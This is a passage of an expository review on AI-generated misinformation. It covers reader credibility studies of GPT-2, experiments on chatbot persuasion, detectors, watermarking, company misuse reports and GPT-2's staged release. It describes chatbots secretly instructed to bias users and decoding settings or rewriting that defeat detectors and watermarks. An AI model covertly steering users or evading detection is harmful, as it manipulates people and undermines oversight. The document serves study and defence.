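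Accuracy ratings differed more between versions than believability or clarity ratings did. But believability mattered more than accuracy when readers judged a story's credibility, and many explained away the errors they noticed. This helps explain why the overall scores were so close.

Most readers had no means of checking the story. One said they had heard about the missile launches but weren't sure of the ambassador's name. Readers without such knowledge can only judge whether a story fits what they already expect of North Korea and the American president. One reader of a story by the smallest of the three models wrote, "Sounds like something Trump would let happen." Another, given a story by the same model, objected that it described two long nuclear wars between the countries. Several readers suspected fake news, but none said that a machine might have written it.

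A single article about a distant diplomatic dispute can't show how readers would judge a false report about their own town or employer, which they could check more easily. The readers also weren't representative of Americans, since between 58 and 64 percent had a college degree, compared with about a third of the population, and about half were Democrats. In another of the researchers' experiments, people with degrees were less likely to believe news stories, so the general public might have given GPT-2 higher scores. But some of these paid workers may have skimmed the stories and missed contradictions.

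### Believing a story without changing one's mind

Readers can find a story credible without changing their opinions. For example, they can believe a report that a ship was seized and still think the same of North Korea. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* makes a similar point about liking a message, which often goes along with persuasion but does not guarantee it. To measure persuasion, researchers have to ask readers about the issue itself and compare their answers with those of people who did not see the text.

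Kreps and colleagues tested both belief and persuasion in an experiment on immigration, which they added for the published version. They took articles about migrant caravans from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News and had the largest GPT-2 continue the first sentence of each. Readers' party affiliation affected which stories they believed, but reading the stories did little to change their policy views. Republicans favoured a border wall and Democrats opposed it, whichever version they had read. Most Americans probably had firm opinions about the wall by 2019, which made them hard to persuade, so the result is weaker evidence about issues that people have barely considered.

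In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked 697 people to judge whether tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change were true or false. On a scale where 1 means always correct, people were better at recognising true tweets when GPT-3 had written them (0.84, against 0.72 for tweets by real users) and slightly worse at recognising false ones (0.89 against 0.92). The study did not measure whether the tweets changed people's opinions.

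In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write articles modelled on covert propaganda that investigators had linked to Russia or Iran, and surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among people who read nothing, 24.4 percent agreed with the propaganda's main claims, compared with 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's articles and 47.4 percent of those who read the original propaganda. Human editing or selection could make GPT-3's articles as persuasive as the originals.

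This effect is far larger than the one in the immigration experiment, probably because the questions were different. Goldstein and colleagues asked about specific factual claims on which many readers had no settled opinion, such as who the victims of American drone strikes were. They also asked right after people read the text, so the result does not show how long the change lasted.

### Persuasion by conversation

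A chatbot can answer a person's objections, which an article can't do. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on about 77,000 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

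The persuasive effect was 11.8 points for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52 percent more persuasive. A month after a single conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results may be compatible, because the advantage of conversation was only about 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is easy to miss without a very large sample. Both studies found little benefit from tailoring arguments to the individual.

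Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what made models more persuasive and used a language model with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold increase in training computation | 1.6 | Accuracy rose with size when later training was the same |
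| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 | 2.2 points fewer |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 16 points fewer for the newer GPT-4o |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | Not given |

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, while strategies such as appealing to the person's moral values worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. When told to use facts, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62 percent of them were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

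False claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims, not the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it did not become significantly more persuasive. The side effect is still serious. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. An average conversation in the study had about one inaccurate claim.

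People may be harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment on the 2024 American presidential election with more than 2,000 participants. Talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

Distrust weakens these effects without removing them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. The conversations corrected misconceptions, but the effect was 28 percent smaller when a short message had warned people that the model was biased against their party.

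### From opinions to signatures

Someone who agrees a little more with a cause may still do nothing about it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). To sign, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. In the first of two studies, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. In the second, which used different persuasion strategies, the increase was 19.7 points.

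The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Instructions to provide information were among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for signatures, which they increased by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies increased signatures the most, by 23.7 points. The correlation between the two effects across the eight strategies was only 0.18, but with so few strategies even a correlation of 0.6 would not have been statistically significant, so the two effects could still be related.

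Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signatures came mostly from people who did. A study that measures only opinions could therefore miss much of what a model can do for a political campaign. But signing a petition is easy, so the result may not apply to more demanding behaviour.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only in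 passing and only when the subject came up naturally.

After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The researchers estimate that if the question had been a ballot measure, the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points. They estimate that the secret campaign would have changed it by 1 point, which is not distinguishable from zero.

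One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the users whose chatbot had secret instructions had seen it do so. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent of these users still never saw a mention. Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Among people who received the argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

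The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because participants answered immediately after it, while the last secret mention could have been weeks earlier. The delay probably doesn't account for a tenfold difference. If about 40 percent of the effect lasted a month, as in the British experiment, the open conversation would still have had about four times the effect of the secret campaign.

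Secret bias works better when people do discuss the subject. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with the chatbot, which was secretly biased in favour of social media for some of them. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. A company might therefore have more influence by biasing its chatbot's answers to questions people already ask than by having the chatbot keep bringing up the company's cause.

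### From survey effects to social harm

A large effect in a survey is not in itself evidence of harm to society. To get from one to the other, an argument needs at least four premises:

1. People will come across the persuasive text in ordinary life.
2. They will pay enough attention to it to be affected.
3. Models will make persuasion much cheaper.
4. The generated text will add to the persuasion people already meet, not just replace what human writers produce.

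Experiments usually guarantee exposure by assigning every participant a text or a conversation. Outside experiments, a false article reaches people only through a website or account that has readers, and a political chatbot reaches only people who want to discuss politics. Velez and colleagues cite data from Anthropic showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026. A company could have its chatbot raise politics more often, but even the restrained campaign in their experiment made users less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. Still, a small share of the conversations on a popular service could involve many people.

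Paying participants makes it hard to judge how much attention people would give a persuasive text they came across themselves. In the British experiment on political issues, participants averaged seven exchanges, although they could stop after two and still receive full payment. This suggests that people will continue a political conversation once they have started one. It doesn't show that they would start one without being paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on persuasion in practice.

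How much a campaign saves by using a language model depends on how much of its budget goes to writing. If it spends $1,000 on writing articles and $9,000 on getting people to see them, free text cuts its costs by only 10 percent. Using GPT-2 in 2019 also required someone to pick out its better stories. For conversations, labour is most of the cost. At $15 an hour, a million nine-minute conversations would cost $2.25 million in wages, and a model could hold them for much less. It doesn't have to be a leading model, since a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model chose the Llama model's replies.

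Based on the results from Goldstein and colleagues, a government that replaced its human propagandists with GPT-3 and changed nothing else would persuade slightly fewer people, with 43.5 percent of readers agreeing instead of 47.4 percent. Harm would increase only if the government used the savings to reach more people, or if groups that could not afford writers began campaigns. Opponents can use the same models to argue back, which would cancel some of the effect.

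These factors multiply. Suppose a conversation moves opinion by 10 points, 2 percent of voters have such a conversation, and 40 percent of the effect lasts until the election. The average voter's opinion would then move by 10 × 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.08 points. A change this small would not alter the outcome of most elections, but it could alter a very close one, especially if the campaign concentrated on undecided voters.

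Misinformation can do harm without changing anyone's mind. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* argues that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread misinformation during the 2016 American election, was trying to entrench people's existing attitudes. A flood of false stories might also make citizens stop listening to the news. An experiment that measures only the average change in opinion would miss both effects. If supporters and opponents each became more extreme, for example, the average might not move.

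## Detecting generated text and looking for misuse

Researchers can study generated text already online by searching for it with detectors or by looking for the people misusing a model. Experiments with paid readers can't show how much of this text people encounter or who is producing it. Detectors are often accurate on the kind of text they were trained on but much less accurate on other kinds. OpenAI found almost no misuse of GPT-2 on public forums in 2019, but it now regularly finds propagandists among ChatGPT's users. Both methods miss people whose activity researchers can't observe.

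### Three kinds of detector

Solaiman and colleagues tested three kinds of detector on equal numbers of GPT-2 texts and human-written web pages, so random guessing would be right half the time.

The simplest detector counts how often each word and each pair of neighbouring words occurs in a text, and gives less weight to those that are common in most texts. Logistic regression then turns the weighted counts into a probability that the text is generated. For example, if GPT-2 uses "however" more often than people do, each "however" raises that probability.

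The second kind of detector needs no training examples. It runs the text through a language model, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens and labels the text as generated if the total is above a threshold. This works because many decoding methods choose probable words more consistently than people do.

The third kind of detector is a pretrained model fine-tuned on labelled examples of human and generated text. OpenAI used RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT, for its detector.

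| Detector | Text tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Smallest GPT-2, unrestricted sampling | 88% |
| Word counts | Largest GPT-2, unrestricted sampling | 74% |
| Word counts | Smallest GPT-2, top-k with k = 40 | 97% |
| Word counts | Largest GPT-2, top-k with k = 40 | 93% |
| Probability threshold | GPT-2, top-k with k = 40 | 83–85% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Largest GPT-2 | about 95% |

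Text from larger models was harder to detect, and so were short texts. RoBERTa's accuracy passed 90 percent at about 70 words.

The training examples mattered as much as the type of detector. A RoBERTa detector trained only on top-k text from the largest GPT-2 was 99.1 percent accurate on similar text but 50.2 percent accurate on text from unrestricted sampling, which is no better than guessing. When trained on nucleus-sampled text instead, it was at least 94.4 percent accurate on every model size and sampling method tested. Fine-tuning the generator also reduced accuracy, which fell to 76 percent after OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and left the detection method unchanged.

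### Grover and the case for releasing generators

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, date and publication. Its largest version was the same size as the largest GPT-2, and readers rated propaganda rewritten by Grover as slightly more trustworthy than the original. They then fine-tuned a copy of Grover to distinguish Grover's articles from human-written ones, using 5,000 of each. This detector was 92 percent accurate, compared with 73 percent for the best of the other detectors. They concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, and that developers should release strong generators so that others can build detectors from them.

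Much of that 19-point lead comes from size. The detector that scored 92 percent had 1.5 billion weights, while none of its rivals had more than 355 million. The paper's detailed results allow a fairer comparison, on articles by the largest Grover:

| Approximate size of detector | Grover | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 71.3% | 67.7% | 67.2% |
| 355 million | 79.5% | 70.1% | 68.0% |
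| 1.5 billion | 91.6% | not tested | not tested |

(These results put the best rival at 70.1 percent, slightly below the 73 percent in the paper's summary.)

At equal sizes, Grover was still the best detector of its own text, by 4 to 9 points. Solaiman and colleagues found instead that RoBERTa, which isn't designed to write, detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 of the same size did. The studies used different kinds of text, so both results could be right, but they show that the generator is not always the best detector.

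Even without that, there is a case for release, because defenders need examples to train detectors on and a weaker model can supply them. When Zellers and colleagues trained a detector on only a few dozen or a few hundred articles from the largest Grover model, it did little better than guessing. Adding thousands of articles from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to about 78 percent.

Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release has benefits for defence, but replied that it also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. A developer can also publish a model's output and keep its weights private, as OpenAI did in May 2019 with samples from all four sizes of GPT-2. Defenders can then train detectors on the samples without anyone gaining a new generator. However, they can't test what the model writes after fine-tuning, which made OpenAI's own detection worse. The dispute therefore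 depends on whether outsiders would gain more from studying fine-tuned versions than attackers would gain from making them, which neither study measured.

### Why most flagged texts may be human

The accuracy of 95 percent comes from tests in which half of the texts are generated. When generated texts are rarer, a larger share of the flagged texts are human-written. Suppose a moderator checks 10,000 posts, of which 1 percent are generated, with a detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds. It flags 95 of the 100 generated posts and 495 of the 9,900 human posts. Only 95 of the 590 flagged posts, or 16 percent, are generated.

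In general, the share of flagged texts that are generated is

(r × t) / (r × t + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of all texts that are generated, t is the share of generated texts that the detector flags, and f is its false-positive rate, the share of human texts that it flags. Lowering f helps most when generated text is rare. In the moderator's case, a false-positive rate of 1 percent would raise the result from 16 to 49 percent, and a rate of 0.1 percent would raise it to 91 percent. Catching all 100 generated posts instead of 95 would raise it only to 17 percent.

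OpenAI judged that its detector, at 95 percent accuracy, was not accurate enough to use alone, and recommended combining it with human judgement and metadata, meaning information about a text other than its content. For example, a platform can check how quickly an account writes or how many accounts share an IP address. These signals don't depend on the wording, so they stay useful even if a model's prose becomes indistinguishable from a person's.

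### What readers notice and what machines count

Human judgement can help because people and detectors make different mistakes. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) generated text with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and three sampling methods. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise the output of each method and gave the same task to university students who had first discussed ten examples as a group. The texts were about 192 tokens long.

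| Sampling method | BERT | Word counts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| Unrestricted | 79% | 59% | 71% |

Top-k text was the easiest for classifiers to detect and the hardest for the students. By excluding unlikely words, top-k sampling avoids many of the odd phrases that readers notice. But it also overuses common words, a pattern that readers rarely spot in a single passage but classifiers easily learn from hundreds of thousands of examples. The students caught errors of meaning that BERT missed, such as a description of Atlanta as the "information hub of the nation's capital".

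A developer who chooses a decoding method only because readers like the results may therefore make the text easier to detect. Someone judging how human-like a model's writing is needs both kinds of test, because each misses faults the other finds.

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) tried to combine human judgement with statistical detection by showing readers how predictable each word is. The tool runs a text through a small GPT-2 and colours each word by its rank among the model's predictions. The ten most likely words are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and everything else purple. Human writing usually has a scattering of red and purple, because people sometimes choose surprising words. GPT-2's article about the unicorns had very little red and no purple.

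Gehrmann and colleagues asked 35 students to judge whether texts were real, first without the colours and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 54 to 72 percent. Three of every five texts were generated, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60 percent, more than the students averaged without the tool. But everyone used the tool in the second round, after a short tutorial, so practice could explain some of the gain. GPT-2's texts were also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours the likely words that the colours reveal.

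GLTR's statistics did much worse in the study by Ippolito and colleagues, where a classifier that used its four categories was right only 52 to 53 percent of the time. They attribute this to their human texts, which were web pages like those in GPT-2's training data, whereas Gehrmann and colleagues had compared GPT-2 with children's books, newspapers and scientific abstracts. This may not be the whole explanation. Top-k sampling with k = 40 never picks a word outside the model's top 40, so a text made that way should have no red or purple words, and even a simple classifier should be able to detect their absence.

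### Newer detectors and unfamiliar text

Many detectors now report near-perfect accuracy. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) tested whether this accuracy holds when decoding settings change. The study used Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, to write a counterpart to each of 2,000 human texts of 11 kinds under 37 settings.

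One of the detectors they tested, Binoculars, refines the probability threshold. It divides how unpredictable a text is for one language model by how unpredictable a second model's predictions are for the first. If the two values are 2.4 and 3.0, the score is 0.8. Human text tends to score higher because people choose less predictable words, and in this study a score below about 0.9 indicated generated text. Fast-DetectGPT, the other detector of this type, uses a similar comparison.

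The results are in AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random generated text a more machine-like score than a random human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the detector almost always ranks human texts as more machine-like than generated ones.

| Decoding setting | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Perplexity of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
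| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 10 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 11 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 612 |
| Mild penalty for repeating words | 0.07 | 0.44 | 108 |

(The human texts had a perplexity of 14.)

Both detectors rely on generated text being more predictable than human text, and they fail when a setting makes it less predictable. A second threshold for unusually high scores could fix this for Binoculars, but Fast-DetectGPT's scores for human and generated text overlapped too much for this to work. The failure at higher temperatures is less of a concern because the text soon becomes nonsense that any reader would notice.

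A fine-tuned RoBERTa did much better. After training on a mixture of all 37 settings, it was at least 95 percent accurate on each. But when Dubois and colleagues replaced the test's human news articles with ones from another source, its average accuracy fell to 72 percent. If the test had equal numbers of human and generated texts, and RoBERTa still detected about 96 percent of the generated ones, it must have wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. It had apparently learned the features of the human texts in its training data more than those of human writing in general.

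This is a serious problem for anyone who accuses a person of using a model, because that person's writing was almost certainly not in the training data. A false-positive rate measured on one collection of articles may not apply to a student's essays. Dubois and colleagues say that detectors should never be the only basis for punishing someone.

These detectors are fairly small, and larger ones may do better. A school or platform would still need to know how often a detector flags people who write like its own students or users.

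### Watermarking

A developer can make detection easier by leaving a statistical mark in the text as the model writes it. In one common design, a secret key and the previous token determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into two halves, one called green. The system slightly raises the probability of the green tokens before choosing the next token. The split changes at every step, so readers see no pattern. Someone with the key can reconstruct each split and count the green tokens.

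A person who doesn't know the key will pick green tokens about half the time. In a text of n tokens with g green ones, the detector calculates

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is 30/7.07, or 4.2. A human text would reach that count less than once in 50,000 times, as long as it doesn't repeat itself much. In the moderator's 10,000 posts, this threshold would produce less than one false alarm on average, instead of 495.

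The false-positive rate is calculated from the random division, not from a sample of human writing, so unfamiliar writers are no more likely to be wrongly flagged. However, a watermark is hard to detect in a short text. In 20 tokens, a person has about a 13 percent chance of picking 13 or more green ones, the same 65 percent share. Text with little freedom of wording, such as a list of capital cities, leaves little room for a mark, and thorough rewriting weakens it. Watermarking also requires the developer's cooperation. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the watermark, so the absence of a mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

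### Counting generated articles on news sites

Researchers can also use detectors to estimate how much generated text the public encounters. *Machine-Made Media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) collected 15.46 million articles that 3,074 English-language news sites published between January 2022 and May 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Other researchers and a media-rating site had classified 2,015 of the sites as mainstream and 1,059 as unreliable.

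Earlier detectors covered only particular models, were easy to fool or had unreleased weights, so Hanley and Durumeric built their own by fine-tuning DeBERTa on text from 19 models, including paraphrased articles. For comparison, they tested OpenAI's 2019 RoBERTa detector, which caught about 5 percent of articles by GPT-3.5 and about 0.1 percent of human articles that ChatGPT had rewritten. At its normal probability threshold of 0.5, the new detector wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of human articles from 2015. Raising the threshold to 0.98 cut this to 1 percent, but it also reduced the share of ChatGPT's rewritten articles that the detector caught from 82 to 64 percent.

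| Type of site | Flagged, January 2022 | Flagged, May 2023 | Immediate jump after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 0.88% | 1.39% | 0.04 points (not significant) |
| Unreliable | 0.39% | 2.22% | 0.50 points |

Hanley and Durumeric estimate that the share of text flagged as machine-generated rose by 474 percent on unreliable sites, compared with 57 percent on mainstream ones. In both groups, the increase was largest on the least popular sites.

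The 474 percent figure is uncertain because the share flagged at the start is so close to the detector's error rate. If the detector catches 64 percent of generated articles and wrongly flags 0.3 percent of human-written ones on unreliable sites, the true share would have risen from 0.14 to 3.0 percent, a 21-fold increase. With no false positives, it would have risen from 0.6 to 3.5 percent, less than sixfold. The absolute increase is more reliable, since it is between 2 and 3 percentage points in both cases.

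False positives also make the mainstream figures hard to interpret. In January 2022 the detector flagged 42.5 percent of the articles on OpenSecrets, a site that tracks money in American politics. It also flagged a Reuters report that listed movements in stock indexes. Some news organisations generate such reports automatically, but a journalist following a strict formula might write much the same text.

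Hanley and Durumeric also ran a check that didn't depend on the detector. They searched for phrases that ChatGPT uses when it refuses a request or explains its limits, such as "as an AI language model", and found 570 articles on 280 sites. The rate rose from apparently none at the start of 2022 to nearly six a day by the end of April 2023. Some of these may be human-written articles quoting ChatGPT, since technology news sites were among the top sources. Still, the two methods give the same timing for the increase, which is good evidence that it was real. Neither method shows that the articles were false or that many people read them.

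### Watching public forums

An article can be generated and harmless, so counting generated text is not the same as finding misuse. In 2019 OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 directly, by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues divided the people they were worried about into three tiers:

| Tier | Who they are | What OpenAI could observe |
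|---|---|---|
| Low skill | Ideologues or curious people with few resources | Public discussion |
| Moderate skill | Programmers who could build a tool for spam or fake articles | Public discussion, shared code |
| Advanced persistent threats | Well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-backed hackers | Very little |

OpenAI found some discussion of misuse, which it attributed to press coverage of GPT-2, and a few explicit plans. The discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning, and OpenAI found no sign that they had written working code. It also learned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but did not say why. When it released the full model in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

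Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, doubted that this monitoring was reliable. He objected that it could mostly find plans that people discussed in public, but not private or future misuse, or the work of the most skilled groups. OpenAI had admitted much of this itself, saying that it could not devote significant resources to the most skilled groups, which it also considered most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2. The objection is therefore more to how much a decision about release can rely on OpenAI's finding than to the finding itself.

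Research partners at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested what such groups could do. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four extremist ideologies and found that each version's output mostly matched the ideology it was trained on. They judged this by the keywords and topics in only a few dozen prompted texts per model, and didn't test whether the text persuaded anyone. Their findings don't conflict with those from the monitoring, which covered what people were seen doing rather than what the model could do.

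The Middlebury researchers also found that Grover detected far less of the text from the fine-tuned models than of ordinary GPT-2 text, but almost never flagged human writing. They argued that such a detector is still useful for investigating a network of accounts. If a detector flags 0.1 percent of human posts, a thousand human posts should produce about one flag. Twenty flags from one network of that size would be very suspicious, even if the detector missed most of the network's generated posts. But investigators need to know the false-positive rate for posts of that kind, and a small test can't establish it. A detector that flags none of 50 human texts could still have a false-positive rate as high as 6 percent.

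### What companies see in their own accounts

When people use a chatbot through a company's website, the company has a record of their requests. It can therefore find misuse that nobody has discussed in public, including some by state-backed groups. OpenAI has published reports on such cases since early 2024.

The reports describe models as one tool among several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different companies' models for different steps. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), one group used ChatGPT to write social media posts, code for logging in to several platforms, and reports on the group's own work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August the company banned Russian accounts that were promoting a self-described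 "expert community" based in Israel.

In October, Antoniuk (2026) described two more campaigns in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, an article for the news site The Record. The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators used ChatGPT to help script audio recordings and forge documents that they passed off as leaks. Some of the false stories reached enough people that fact-checkers responded and officials denied them. But local employees produced much of the centre's published research, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians.

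The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The campaign also generated batches of social media comments, which received few likes, views or replies.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the same pattern more generally, with campaigns that placed stories in established media seeming to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. This fits the argument that propaganda is often harder to distribute than to write. A model can produce a thousand comments in minutes, but an editor must approve an article before it reaches an outlet's readers. ChatGPT also helped with the pitch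 to editors.

Neither campaign depended entirely on a model, and OpenAI said both closely resembled complex operations from before AI. It is hard to say how much ChatGPT added, because nobody knows what the same operators would have achieved without it. Some of the evidence of success also comes from reports that operators wrote for their superiors, who presumably wanted good news. OpenAI checked the campaigns' impact itself, so its findings are more reliable than the operators' claims.

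Companies' reports can't show how common misuse is. Each company sees only the activity on its own service, misses misuse its investigators don't recognise, and chooses which cases to publish. Someone running a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no record with the company. An increase in reported cases could therefore come from more misuse, better detection or both.

### When nobody finds misuse

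Finding no misuse is stronger evidence of its absence when observers are more likely to notice it. Suppose ten groups are misusing a model, and forum monitoring has a 50 percent chance of noticing each one. The chance of missing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent, so finding nothing would be strong evidence that there were fewer groups. If the groups are careful enough that the chance of noticing each is only 5 percent, the chance of missing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so finding nothing would be very weak evidence.

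OpenAI's monitoring in 2019 was reasonable evidence that amateurs were not misusing GPT-2 on a large scale, since amateurs tend to ask for help and share tools in public. It was weak evidence about governments and about the largest GPT-2, which the public could not download until the end of the nine months.

The evidence can also go out of date quickly. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that an easy-to-use interface could let unskilled people misuse language models, though they could not predict when one would appear. ChatGPT provided such an interface three years later, and the share of flagged articles on unreliable news sites jumped soon afterwards.

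## The staged release of GPT-2 and the reaction to it

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version and studying the risks before releasing each larger one. Policy specialists mostly welcomed the caution, but many machine-learning researchers thought it was pointless or suspected a publicity stunt. Two students at Brown University published a model nearly as good as the largest GPT-2 more than two months before OpenAI released that version. OpenAI justified the last step with studies of readers, detectors and misuse, but did not say in its posts what result would have stopped it from releasing the model.

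| Date in 2019 | Model released | Name in early posts | Released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124M | 117M | Paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355M | 345M | Samples from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774M | 762M | First report on risks, template for sharing agreements |
| 5 November | 1.5B | 1.5B | Stronger detector, updated report |

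(M stands for million weights and B for billion.)

OpenAI changed the parameter counts it reported for the three smaller models during the year, so studies of the "762M" and "774M" GPT-2 tested the same model.

### The stated reason and the headlines

In February, OpenAI said that it was holding back the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam. It called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped that fewer would do so at first, leaving time to discuss the consequences.

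Some of the press reported that OpenAI had judged GPT-2 too dangerous to release. The World Economic Forum's *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release* (2019) has a typical headline and a picture of a humanoid robot, although GPT-2 only writes text. In its announcement, OpenAI described a possible danger from large language models in general and admitted doubt about GPT-2 itself, but did not use the words "too dangerous to release".

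Not all the coverage was like this. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, called The Verge's report thoughtful and thorough. Lowe, in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, found some of the headlines "quite apocalyptic", but pointed out that OpenAI had sought the attention by giving journalists access to the model. Other researchers complained that reporters got access before they did.

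The best account of OpenAI's thinking is Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. A senior member of OpenAI told him about generating fake news about Brexit and Miley Cyrus shoplifting while in an airport in the winter of 2018–19. The quality of the text alarmed colleagues. People had already advised OpenAI not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018.

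The same person said that withholding the model was symbolic as well as a guard against misuse, because OpenAI wanted researchers to get used to caution before models became more powerful. In January 2019, Google researchers listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the possible uses of their new design. OpenAI's staff concluded that others would soon publish similar systems without any warning, and wanted to shape the discussion first.

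### How the stages worked

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced that it would release larger versions one by one, with each public model serving as a test for the next. If people used the 355M version for spam, for example, OpenAI could withhold the 774M version. But this method cannot detect harmful uses that need the coherence of the largest model while only smaller ones are available.

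OpenAI said that before releasing the 355M model, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much human work that took, what people were already doing with the small model, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. It judged the 355M model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest, and thought that many groups could already train an equivalent. OpenAI did not say how much each factor counted, and it admitted that it was still uncertain about some of them.

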